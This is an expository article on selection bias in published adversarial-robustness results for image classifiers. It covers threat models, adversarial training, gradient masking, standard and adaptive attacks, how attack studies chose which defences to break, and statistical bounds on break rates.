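# Selection bias in published adversarial-robustness results

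## Defences against adversarial examples and how their robustness is measured

Selection bias distorts published adversarial-robustness results when the defences researchers choose to test are not representative of all existing defences. These defences protect machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets them wrong. For example, a classifier that recognises a photograph of a cat may label it a truck after changes that no person would notice. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences in little more than a decade, but far fewer papers check them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, put the ratio at one re-evaluation paper for every ten defence papers.

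### Threat models and accuracy figures

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. In most image research, the attacker wants any wrong label and knows everything about the model and the defence. This is called the white-box assumption. It comes from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. If a defence draws random numbers while it classifies an image, the attacker knows how it draws them but not which ones will come up.

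The usual limit on changes applies to each pixel separately. A digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. This limit, written as 8/255, is standard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes used in much of this research. Real attackers are not bound by this limit, but Carlini and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a model that fails against changes this small will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though a model that withstands them may fail there too.

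Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within a given threat model. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. An attacker searches for a permitted change to each of those 90 and finds one that works for 40 of them. The model still gets 50 of the 100 right, so its robust accuracy under this attack is 50%. A second, weaker attack works on only 30 of the 90, but these include 10 on which the first attack failed. Together the two attacks succeed on 50 images, which lowers robust accuracy to 40%.

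The example also shows why a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. The true value is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which can take up to 17 values within the limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing the exact figure is intractable in general. An attack searches only a tiny part of this space. If it finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that image, but if it finds none, one may still exist. Other methods prove that no permitted change can alter the predicted label, which gives a lower bound, though often one far below the true value.

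DiffPure shows how far an upper bound on robust accuracy can be from the true value. This defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. An attack using its developers' method of computing gradients left it with a robust accuracy of 74.38% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed the gradients more accurately and got 46.84% for the same defence. *ADBM* (2024) then judged that evaluation insufficient as well, because it still only approximated the gradients.

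### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples made during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a min-max problem, which for $n$ training images reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

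Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The change to the image, $\delta_i$, may not move any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's task is the inner maximisation, finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, while the developer's is the outer minimisation, choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change.

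Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also the most common attack on trained models. PGD starts at a random point within the limit, computes the gradient of the loss (how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value), and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips any value past the limit and repeats, often a hundred times or more.

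"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported a CIFAR-10 model that kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack tried. Madry et al. also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for a handful of images. Because the restarts reached very similar losses, they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiment supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it, so 46% is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst-case attack.

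Later variants of adversarial training use a different loss, add training data or start from a pre-trained network. Most conventional defences are such variants. They change how developers train the model but produce an ordinary differentiable classifier whose gradients an attacker can compute directly, so standard attacks apply unchanged. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but with serious drawbacks: it scales poorly to large models, its robustness does not carry over from one threat model to another, and it reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

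### Unusual defences

Other developers add a mechanism that seems to require a separate attack. A detector, for example, is a separate component that rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial. One method from 2018 used an image's distance to neighbouring inputs to do this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this method missed adversarial examples that the model misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker had not taken the detector into account.

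Input purification runs each image through a preprocessor meant to remove the attacker's changes. Early versions used compression or smoothing, and later ones, such as DiffPure, use image generators. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly suppress or redirect the attacker's changes.

In a randomised model, part of the computation depends on chance. One such model resizes and pads the image at random before classifying it, and another switches off randomly chosen units inside the network. The same image can then get different labels on different runs, which complicates even the definition of robust accuracy.

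A fourth approach alters the network's activations, its input encoding or its training loss. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the *k* largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the input make its predictions change abruptly. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Altered losses are harder to classify because many ordinary variants of adversarial training also use a new loss. A loss counts as unusual if standard attacks stop working properly on the model it produces.

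### Gradient masking

PGD can only increase the loss if the gradient gives it a useful direction. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the defence's design. They identified three causes and a way to overcome each.

A defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker then runs the defence as it is but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For a preprocessor $g$ that barely changes the image, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker can simply pretend that $g$ does nothing:

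$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Randomness can also make gradients unreliable, because a gradient computed from one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore averages gradients over many draws. A defence that repeatedly feeds its output back through a network can make gradients vanish or explode. In that case, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the loop.

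Thermometer encoding shows how gradient masking can inflate published robustness figures. Its developers measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the encoding alone, at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation in the gradient computation and reduced the figure to 0%, no better than an undefended model. The developers' own results had included a warning sign: a version that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another model. A white-box attacker knows more about the model and should do at least as well, so a result like this probably means that the white-box attack lacks a useful gradient. The new attack reduced the combined model's accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved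 on its own.

The remedy of pretending that the preprocessor does nothing works tolerably for blurring and compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found it much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. Masking also occurs in common defences. Adversarial training against a weak, single-step attack can produce it, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, cites work that found it caused overestimates of robustness for TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training.

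### Standard attack suites and adaptive attacks

A standard attack suite is a fixed set of attacks that researchers run the same way on every model. The best known is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and a random search that uses no gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. The variety matters because a model can withstand one attack and fail against another. One model had 89.48% robust accuracy under one of the PGD versions and zero under the other, which used a different loss. Croce and Hein proposed the suite as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

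An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. It can give a much lower figure for robustness than a standard attack. On DiffPure, Lee and Kim measured 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD adapted to the defence's randomness. Including an adaptive attack in a defence paper guarantees little, however. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences, nearly all of which had been tested with an adaptive attack, and got past every one with a better attack. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. For the same reason, the RobustBench leaderboard, which relies on AutoAttack, excludes models with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop inside the classifier. Croce and colleagues knew of no standard test that worked reliably on these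 models.

### When a defence counts as broken

The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds against one defence, while the break rate is the share of defences in a set that count as broken. An attack could fool 40% of the images on each of ten defences and still break none of them. Papers do not always distinguish the two. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models attack defences, reports its agent's break rate of 75% (18 of 24 defences) as an "attack success rate".

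A break rate also depends on what "broken" means, and at least three criteria are in use. In the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark, an attack succeeds if it brings robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy. This rule is easy to apply because it ignores what the developers claimed, but it can count a defence as broken even if they claimed little. Croce and Hein tested one adversarially trained model with a clean accuracy of 86.11% and a claimed robust accuracy of 46.19%. They measured a robust accuracy of 41.47%, less than five points below the claim, but the model still counts as broken under this rule because half of its clean accuracy is 43.06%.

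Tramèr and colleagues instead look for a large fall from the claimed figure, though they set no threshold for "large". This measures how wrong the original evaluation was, so a defence that falls from 90% to 60% fails even though it ends with a higher figure than one that passes by keeping its claimed 45%. The comparison also holds only within the threat model that the developers chose. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack called DiffBreak reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, but DiffBreak does not keep to the usual pixel limit, so its result does not refute a claim made at 8/255.

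The remaining criterion is whether accuracy falls to that of the same model without the defence, as Tramèr and colleagues report for most of their thirteen defences. This criterion comes closest to showing that the added mechanism does nothing, and it can identify failures even when accuracy falls only modestly. When Lee and Kim attacked SODEF, a purification method, with full gradients, its accuracy fell by less than nine points, from 57.76% to 49.28%, but that was below the 53.69% the underlying classifier scored without purification.

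Attack researchers tend to test unusual defences and skip most variants of adversarial training, so the central question is how much their published break rates overstate the rate among defences in general. A related question is whether robustness figures from attack papers, leaderboards and defence papers can be ranked together when they are based on different selections of defences and attacks.

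## How attack researchers choose which defences to study

Much of the published evidence on how often defences fail comes from a few studies that each attacked many defences. These studies used different selection rules, which affected how many conventional defences each could include.

### Choosing by date or by conference

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers released on detecting adversarial examples. The detectors' developers assumed that adversarial examples differ from natural images in some measurable way, and Carlini and Wagner wanted to know which of these differences were real and which only reflected the attacks in use at the time. Three of the detectors used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis (a way of reducing data to its main directions of variation),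 two used other statistical tests, and two relied on randomness or blurring. Attacks tailored to each detector evaded all ten.

Choosing by date leaves researchers little freedom to prefer one defence over another, so Carlini and Wagner's ten successes out of ten fairly describe early detectors, but they aren't evidence about other defences. The rule also keeps near-duplicates. Two of the ten detectors train a network to recognise adversarial examples, one by giving the classifier an extra class for them and the other with a separate yes-or-no classifier. Carlini and Wagner got such similar results for the two that they described one of their attacks only once, but both detectors count towards the total.

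Athalye and colleagues chose the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed robustness only against attackers who cannot see inside the model. They made an exception to include a detection method based on distances to neighbouring inputs, which its developers had not proposed as a defence as such.

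Two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training: the version by Mądry and colleagues and a variant called cascade adversarial training. They were also the only two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Because nobody had picked the defences for being interesting, adversarial training's two-in-nine share roughly reflects what one conference accepted that year. Researchers lost this advantage in later studies, when they began to choose defences for the ideas behind them.

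### One defence per idea

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, and that clearly illustrated some concept. They took acceptance as a sign that independent reviewers found the defence interesting and sound. When two defences used the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the team picked only one, so dozens of similar variants of adversarial training could fill at most one place.

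The study covered thirteen defences from about two years. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the study, Carlini (2020) describes them simply as defences that "looked interesting". He estimated that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between fifty and a hundred submissions proposing defences. That makes 150 to 300 in a single round of the three conferences, though some may have been the same paper submitted again.

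The paper explains each choice in a short passage. Some defences represented a type:

- One defence replaced the usual training loss. Tramèr and colleagues took it as representative of many that do so, and expected it to be strong because it improved on an earlier defence.
- A generative classifier, which models how images of each class arise, represented an approach that researchers had often supposed to be more robust.
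- Three defences were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. One used error-correcting codes, another a training term that rewards diversity, and a third, EMPIR, models of different numerical precision.

Tramèr and colleagues chose other defences because they looked strong or surprising. The k-winners-take-all network deliberately destroys gradients. Earlier work had called gradient masking a fundamental flaw, so a working defence of this kind would have contradicted the accepted view. ME-Net, which discards pixels at random and reconstructs the image, resembled defences that attackers had already broken. But its developers had tested it thoroughly with adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know why those attacks had failed. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses an adversarially trained detector for each class. Its developers "seemed to have done everything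 right", and the attackers initially expected it to survive.

Tramèr and colleagues chose two more defences because they were unusual. The robust sparse Fourier transform defends against an attacker who changes only a few pixels but may change them a lot, and few defences address this threat model. The temporal dependency defence detects adversarial audio in speech recognition, and was the only defence they had seen at these conferences that did not deal with image classification.

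The remaining three defences offered lessons in how to attack. Mixup inference is a randomised defence, a type that is notoriously hard to evaluate. It averages a model's outputs over random blends of the input with other images. The other two are detectors that add noise to an input and check how the model's output changes. One illustrated the misconception that all adversarial examples share the peculiarities of those that standard attacks produce. The other made it difficult to write a single differentiable loss for the attacker to optimise.

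These reasons do not amount to a search for easy targets. Choosing defences that look strong should lower the break rate, if it has any effect, while choosing a defence because it rests on a misconception should raise it. But only a few of the passages consider how common an approach is, so the procedure does not ensure that the thirteen are representative of published defences.

Tramèr and colleagues also applied the one-per-idea rule loosely, since the thirteen include three ensembles and two similar noise-based detectors. They say they discovered only afterwards that some of their choices fail in similar ways. With the ensembles, however, earlier results influenced later choices. After one ensemble failed, they selected another to see whether it would do better, and they justified adding EMPIR because it took a different approach from the previous two, which had not worked. A footnote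 states that the paper reports every defence they initially selected and that they did not pick evaluations by their results. This rules out unreported failed attacks, which is a strength of the study, but it does not mean the thirteen were fixed in advance.

None of the thirteen defences is a plain variant of adversarial training, although k-winners-take-all and ME-Net also had adversarially trained versions, and the strongest version of mixup inference used an adversarially trained model. The diversity ensemble, which changes only the training objective, is the closest to a conventional defence.

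Studying only defences that a conference has accepted could lower or raise the break rate. Many defences released only as preprints have obvious flaws, and Carlini is not worried about these because they never get accepted. Leaving them out should lower the break rate. But he also complains that conferences seem to accept a defence only if it claims to work in every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and that basically any paper making such a claim is wrong. If he is right, conferences favour exaggerated claims, which raises the break rate. He gives no figures to show which effect is larger.

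### The AutoAdvExBench funnel

Carlini and colleagues wanted *AutoAdvExBench* to cover more defences than any previous paper, so they started from the whole literature and narrowed it down in steps.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Collect almost all papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in ten years | 612,495 |
| Keep those that a simple text classifier links to adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
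| Keep those that the language model GPT-4o judges to be potentially about defences | 1,652 |
| Keep those with public code, then select by hand the papers that certainly propose defences and differ from one another | 211 |
| Keep those whose code the researchers could get to work | 46 |

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one implementation. Carlini and colleagues added 24 more from a Google self-study course, whose authors had rewritten known defences to make them easy to analyse. The full benchmark has 75 entries.

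Conventional defences were cut most heavily when the selection was narrowed from 1,652 papers to 211. Carlini and colleagues explain that dozens of variants of adversarial training differ in ways that matter for training but "make no difference from an evaluation perspective". They argue that an attack on one variant would very probably work on the others, so they aimed to include only one or a few.

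They do not report how many variants they dropped for this reason. The same step also removed papers without code and papers that were not about defences. They had instructed GPT-4o to err on the side of inclusion, so there may have been many papers of the latter kind. In all, 1,441 papers dropped out (1,652 minus 211). The variants among them could number a few dozen or many hundreds, so these figures are not enough to calculate what share of the literature conventional defences make up.

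The hand selection kept some conventional defences. Roughly ten of the 46 papers train ordinary classifiers on adversarial examples, including TRADES, MART and adversarial weight perturbation. This is more than "one or a few", but probably still a much smaller share than among all published defences.

The last step removed 165 of the 211 papers (78%), usually because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The benchmark therefore favours defences with well-maintained code, though Carlini and colleagues stress that removal does not mean a paper was wrong. It is unclear whether conventional or unusual defences benefit more.

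The collection also includes defences from earlier studies, six of the thirteen from Tramèr and colleagues and four of the nine from Athalye and colleagues, so anyone who adds up breaks across these studies will count some defences twice. The list of 46 papers also repeats two titles.

### What the agents broke

Carlini and colleagues then built an agent, a language model that can read files and run code, to attack each defence. The agent first gets the defence to run as a single function, then makes that function differentiable. Next, it tries an attack with one gradient step, and finally it extends the attack to many steps.

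The experiments date from early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the most course exercises, 18 of 24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of these, but it did best on the researchers' original code, breaking 11 of 51. The paper gives conflicting figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original code: 6 of 51 in the text and 9 of 51 in a figure caption. Together, the agents broke 14 of the 51 implementations, though these include three versions of mixup inference and two of a defence called Sabre.

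Most failures happened before the attack stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 implementations to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It managed a one-step attack on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version. A defence may therefore have survived these agents only because its code was awkward. DiffPure survived because no agent produced a working attack on it.

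The adversarially trained models survived for a different reason. The agents got attacks to run on several of them but could not push accuracy below the benchmark's threshold of half the clean accuracy. TRADES fell from 85.4% clean accuracy to 57.2% at worst, and MART from 87.6% to 61.6%. Stronger attacks are possible and may lower these figures. Still, if Carlini and colleagues had kept dozens of similar variants, the agents' break rate would probably have been lower.

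AI companies have since released far more capable models, so the low totals are weak evidence of what agents can do now, but the costs are still relevant. An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so even the most expensive model could attempt all 75 for less than $300. By comparison, Tramèr and his three co-authors spent two months on thirteen defences. Reliable agents would remove one of the main reasons for choosing among defences, since researchers could attack every variant.

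### Attacks on a single defence

Researchers also publish attacks on individual defences, and their choice of defence can depend heavily on the outcome they expect. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes an attack on Sabre, though the post does not name it. Carlini chose Sabre partly because it appeared at IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference that had accepted another defence with impossible claims the year before.

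Sabre's developers reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against an attacker who could change each pixel by half the full brightness range. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten classes, a classifier that sees only identical images cannot be right more than about 10% of the time. They also reported higher accuracy with an attack (94%) than without one (83%).

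Carlini changed one line in the developers' attack code, and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers then changed the defence twice, and he broke each version by editing a single line. He says that defences with visible flaws in their evaluation are usually easy to break. A researcher who picks a defence because its claims are impossible therefore picks one that is almost certain to fail, and breaking it provides very little evidence about defences chosen in any other way.

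Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) chose the defence they attacked in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because it looked promising. The defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network. Its developers claimed near-record robustness without adversarial training, high clean accuracy and little computation. Attacks on the model also produced image changes that resembled the target class, as researchers had previously seen in robust models.

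Adaptive attacks reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, at the usual limit of 8/255. If its claims had held, the defence would have been a fourth way to make models robust, after adversarial training, training that yields a provable guarantee, and randomised smoothing, which combines a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image.

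Two teams attacked this defence independently before combining their results. One team had to correct an earlier report after one of the defence's developers found a bug that had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Few defences get this much scrutiny, and this one got it because its claims were surprising.

Zhang and colleagues also write that defences tested only by experiment, apart from those based on adversarial training, "all end up broken without exception". This can describe only defences that someone has attacked. Many others have never been independently attacked, and we cannot infer from the statement how many of them would survive.

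### Why attackers look for new failures

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote every attack study described so far in this section. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) claims to have co-authored more attacks on adversarial-example defences than the rest of the research community combined. Elsewhere he says he has broken over thirty published defences. The ten detectors, the seven defences broken at ICLR 2018 and the thirteen from 2020 add up to thirty. If his count is right, most of the record depends on how three papers chose their defences and, to a large extent, on what interests one person.

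He says he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it, and calls a defence "just a puzzle waiting to be solved". He also thinks the work is important, because nobody can fix a system without knowing that it is broken. Neither motive requires him to attack a representative sample of defences, and enjoyment gives him little reason to study a new variant of adversarial training that behaves like the last one.

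Publishing conventions favour the same choices. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics typically do not count breaking one defence as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to identify new failures that affect many defences. Attacks on a single defence are published, as the Sabre case shows, but usually when something else makes them newsworthy.

Carlini followed a similar rule in his earlier work on web security. He found about a hundred vulnerabilities in websites and reported them to the developers, but seldom published them because others could learn little from them. He thinks publication matters when a flaw belongs to a new class, since other developers can then avoid the same mistake. This rule is sensible for spreading knowledge, but it makes the published cases a poor guide to how often systems fail.

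New ways for defences to fail have also become harder to find. Athalye and colleagues had to develop new attack techniques in 2018, but two years later Tramèr and colleagues found that existing tools were enough. Carlini had hoped the thirteen defences would fail in new and interesting ways, but reported that they failed much as earlier ones had. An attacker who wants to publish something new therefore has good reason to look for defences with unfamiliar mechanisms rather than test another familiar one.

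Few people work on breaking published defences. In 2024, Carlini estimated that hundreds, if not thousands, of people could break the defences that appear at top conferences, and he was surprised that dozens were not racing to do so. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence before he did. The offer covers only four security conferences, because machine-learning conferences accept too many defences.

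Developers have even less reason to attack their own defences. Carlini points out that someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences do not accept negative results. The published literature therefore lacks many defences whose developers tested them hard enough to find the flaw. Attack researchers choose from the published defences, which over-represent those that passed weak tests.

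### How much attention conventional defences get

Attack researchers also study adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues is in both the ICLR 2018 study and *AutoAdvExBench*, and attackers routinely compare other defences with adversarially trained models. Tramèr and colleagues judged the adversarially trained version of ME-Net a failure partly because it kept only 32% accuracy, while adversarial training alone gave the same kind of network over 40%. They also grew suspicious of the diversity ensemble because its developers reported higher robustness than that of a leading adversarially trained model. The best-known adversarially trained models are probably among the most frequently attacked.

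The many variants of existing defences get little individual attention. Developers test them with PGD or AutoAttack, and the RobustBench leaderboard runs AutoAttack on those submitted to it. A variant may thus face thousands of attack steps per image without any independent researcher reading its code or looking for a weakness specific to it, so it has hardly been tested with adaptive attacks.

Researchers can put far more work into attacking unusual defences. To attack k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random changes to the image at each of 100 steps. Their first attack on a noise-based detector took several minutes per image and sometimes failed, so they devised a faster search. They chose both methods after studying how each defence worked.

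Researchers may reasonably adapt their attacks less when testing a conventional defence. When gradients are informative, PGD already suits the model, and a specially designed attack might add little. When Athalye and colleagues tested the Mądry model, ordinary gradient-based attacks found some adversarial examples, but the results were consistent with its developers' claims.

Standard attacks still have to be run properly, as the diversity ensemble shows. Its developers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01, using attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. A different published attack then reduced it to 0%.

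Nearly all of this drop came from better settings for an attack the developers had already used. A defence that changes only the training can therefore be badly overrated, and an afternoon of tuning an existing attack may be enough to expose the error. AutoAttack, which sets its step sizes automatically, would probably catch many such errors if someone ran it on the models.

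## What a share of broken defences does and does not estimate

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined. Athalye and colleagues then broke seven of nine defences, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of theirs, for a total of 30 out of 32, or 94%. These breaks are hardly in dispute. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences they attacked. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. It is much less clear whether a similar share of the defences that nobody chose to attack would break.

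### The inflation argument

The argument that such figures are too high has three premises: attack researchers test unusual defences at a higher rate than conventional ones, unusual defences break more often, and readers apply the resulting break rate to all defences.

A study over-represents unusual defences only if it tests a larger share of them than of conventional ones. A study of 18 unusual defences and 2 conventional ones would be representative if nine in ten published defences were unusual. Checking this would require a count of the published defences of each kind, and there seems to be none. The selection rules are indirect evidence of over-representation, because most conventional defences are variants of adversarial training, and a rule that allows one defence per idea lowers their chance of selection. The ICLR 2018 study did not over-represent unusual defences, since it covered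 nearly every defence of a certain type that one conference accepted. Its break rate needs no correction as long as readers apply it only to that conference.

Testing whether unusual defences break more often than conventional ones requires the same criterion for a break and equally good attacks on both. Otherwise, a difference in break rates may only reflect how hard the attackers tried. If both kinds break equally often, researchers' preference for attacking one kind doesn't bias published break rates. If conventional defences break more often, a preference for attacking unusual ones makes published break rates too low.

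In some settings, unusual mechanisms may even help. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) examined defences against adversarial patches, which are patterns covering only part of an image, such as a printed sticker, that stop a model from recognising objects. Adaptive attacks got past many of these defences, but defences built on complex or random models were relatively robust. PAD, which uses a large model to divide images into regions, held up well, while attackers easily bypassed SAC, a simpler defence. DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, did better than NutNet, another defence based on a generative model.

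This is only weak evidence against the premise. The four defences compared are unusual, and none is an adversarially trained model. The explanation offered for the PAD and DIFFender results is that complexity and randomness make an attack hard to optimise. Attackers have overcome the same obstacles in many defences for image classifiers, so a better attack may break these two as well.

The premise about readers matters because a break rate becomes an overestimate only when someone applies it to a wider set of defences. The statement that all thirteen of these defences broke is true regardless of how the researchers chose them.

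### How large the error can be

Let $B$ equal 1 for a defence that the researchers would break if they attacked it, and 0 for any other defence. Let $s$ be the chance that they test it. The expected break rate among tested defences then differs from the rate in the population by

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[Bs]}{\mathrm{E}[s]}-\mathrm{E}[B]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(B,s)}{\mathrm{E}[s]}$$

where $\mathrm{E}$ stands for the average over every defence in the population. The first term is the expected number of breaks divided by the expected number of tests, and $\mathrm{E}[B]$ is the population's break rate. The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(B,s)=\mathrm{E}[Bs]-\mathrm{E}[B]\,\mathrm{E}[s]$, measures whether breakable defences have a better chance of selection than others. It is positive if they do, negative if researchers favour defences that hold up, and zero if selection is unrelated to breaking.

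The formula comes from survey statistics, where people who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who do not. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact version, which marks each member of the population 1 if it is in the sample and 0 if it is not. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) instead uses each person's probability of taking part, which corresponds to $s$. This version is approximate because the number of people who answer a web survey varies. If attack researchers set the number of defences in advance, the formula gives the expected error exactly.

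An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 defences, 80 conventional and 20 unusual, and a study tests 2 conventional and 18 unusual ones, picked at random within each kind.

| | Conventional | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences in the population | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Defences that would break | 8 (10%) | 18 (90%) | 26 (26%) |
| Defences in the study | 2 | 18 | 20 |
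| Chance of selection | 2.5% | 90% | 20% on average |
| Expected breaks in the study | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 (82%) |

The study's expected break rate is 82%, which is 56 percentage points above the true rate of 26%. The formula gives the same difference. $\mathrm{E}[Bs]$ is (8 × 0.025 + 18 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.164, and subtracting 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 leaves a covariance of 0.112. Dividing by the average chance of selection, 0.2, gives 0.56.

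The error would remain even if every individual result in the study were correct. It disappears if the researchers test the two kinds in proportion, with 16 conventional and 4 unusual defences, because they would then expect 5.2 breaks in 20. It also disappears if both kinds break at the same rate, whatever the mixture. If the two rates were swapped, so that 90% of conventional and 10% of unusual defences broke, the true rate would be 74% and the same study would give about 18%.

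The formula applies to individual defences, so it also covers the choice of defences within each kind. The overall error depends on how a preference for strong-looking defences, or for obviously flawed ones, combines with the general preference for unusual defences.

A larger study does not necessarily reduce the error. If the chance of selection doubles for every defence, the covariance and the average chance both double, and their ratio stays the same. Meng warns that more data can make us more confident in a wrong answer. For the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. Even with a correlation that small, the answers of 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate, on average, than those of a random sample of about 400.

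The combined count of 30 breaks in 32 carries this risk. If the 32 were a random sample from a large population, a standard 95% confidence interval for the break rate would run from about 80% to 98%, but that interval accounts only for chance error in sampling. In the invented example, a random sample of 20 defences would typically miss the true rate by about 9 percentage points, compared with 56 for the study that favours unusual defences.

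### If a study includes no conventional defences

Suppose the researchers attack all 20 unusual defences, break 18 and leave the 80 conventional ones alone. When a survey misses part of the population entirely, Bethlehem calculates the error as the missing group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between the two groups. Here the error is 0.8 × (90% − 10%), or 64 percentage points, which is the gap between the study's 90% and the true 26%. But the calculation requires the conventional defences' 10% break rate, which these researchers would not know.

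They can still work out the limits. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that if an unobserved quantity has a known minimum and maximum, these imply limits on the average. At one extreme, none of the 80 conventional defences would break, and at the other all of them would:

$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0=0.18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times0.9+0.8\times1=0.98$$

The data are therefore consistent with any break rate from 18% to 98%. The interval is 80 percentage points wide because 80% of the defences are untested, and further attacks on the unusual defences cannot narrow it.

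In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) applied this reasoning to the early pandemic. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test, so without further assumptions the interval for the infection rate was more than 99.5 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. With this and other weak assumptions, their interval for Illinois ran from 0.1% to 51.7%.

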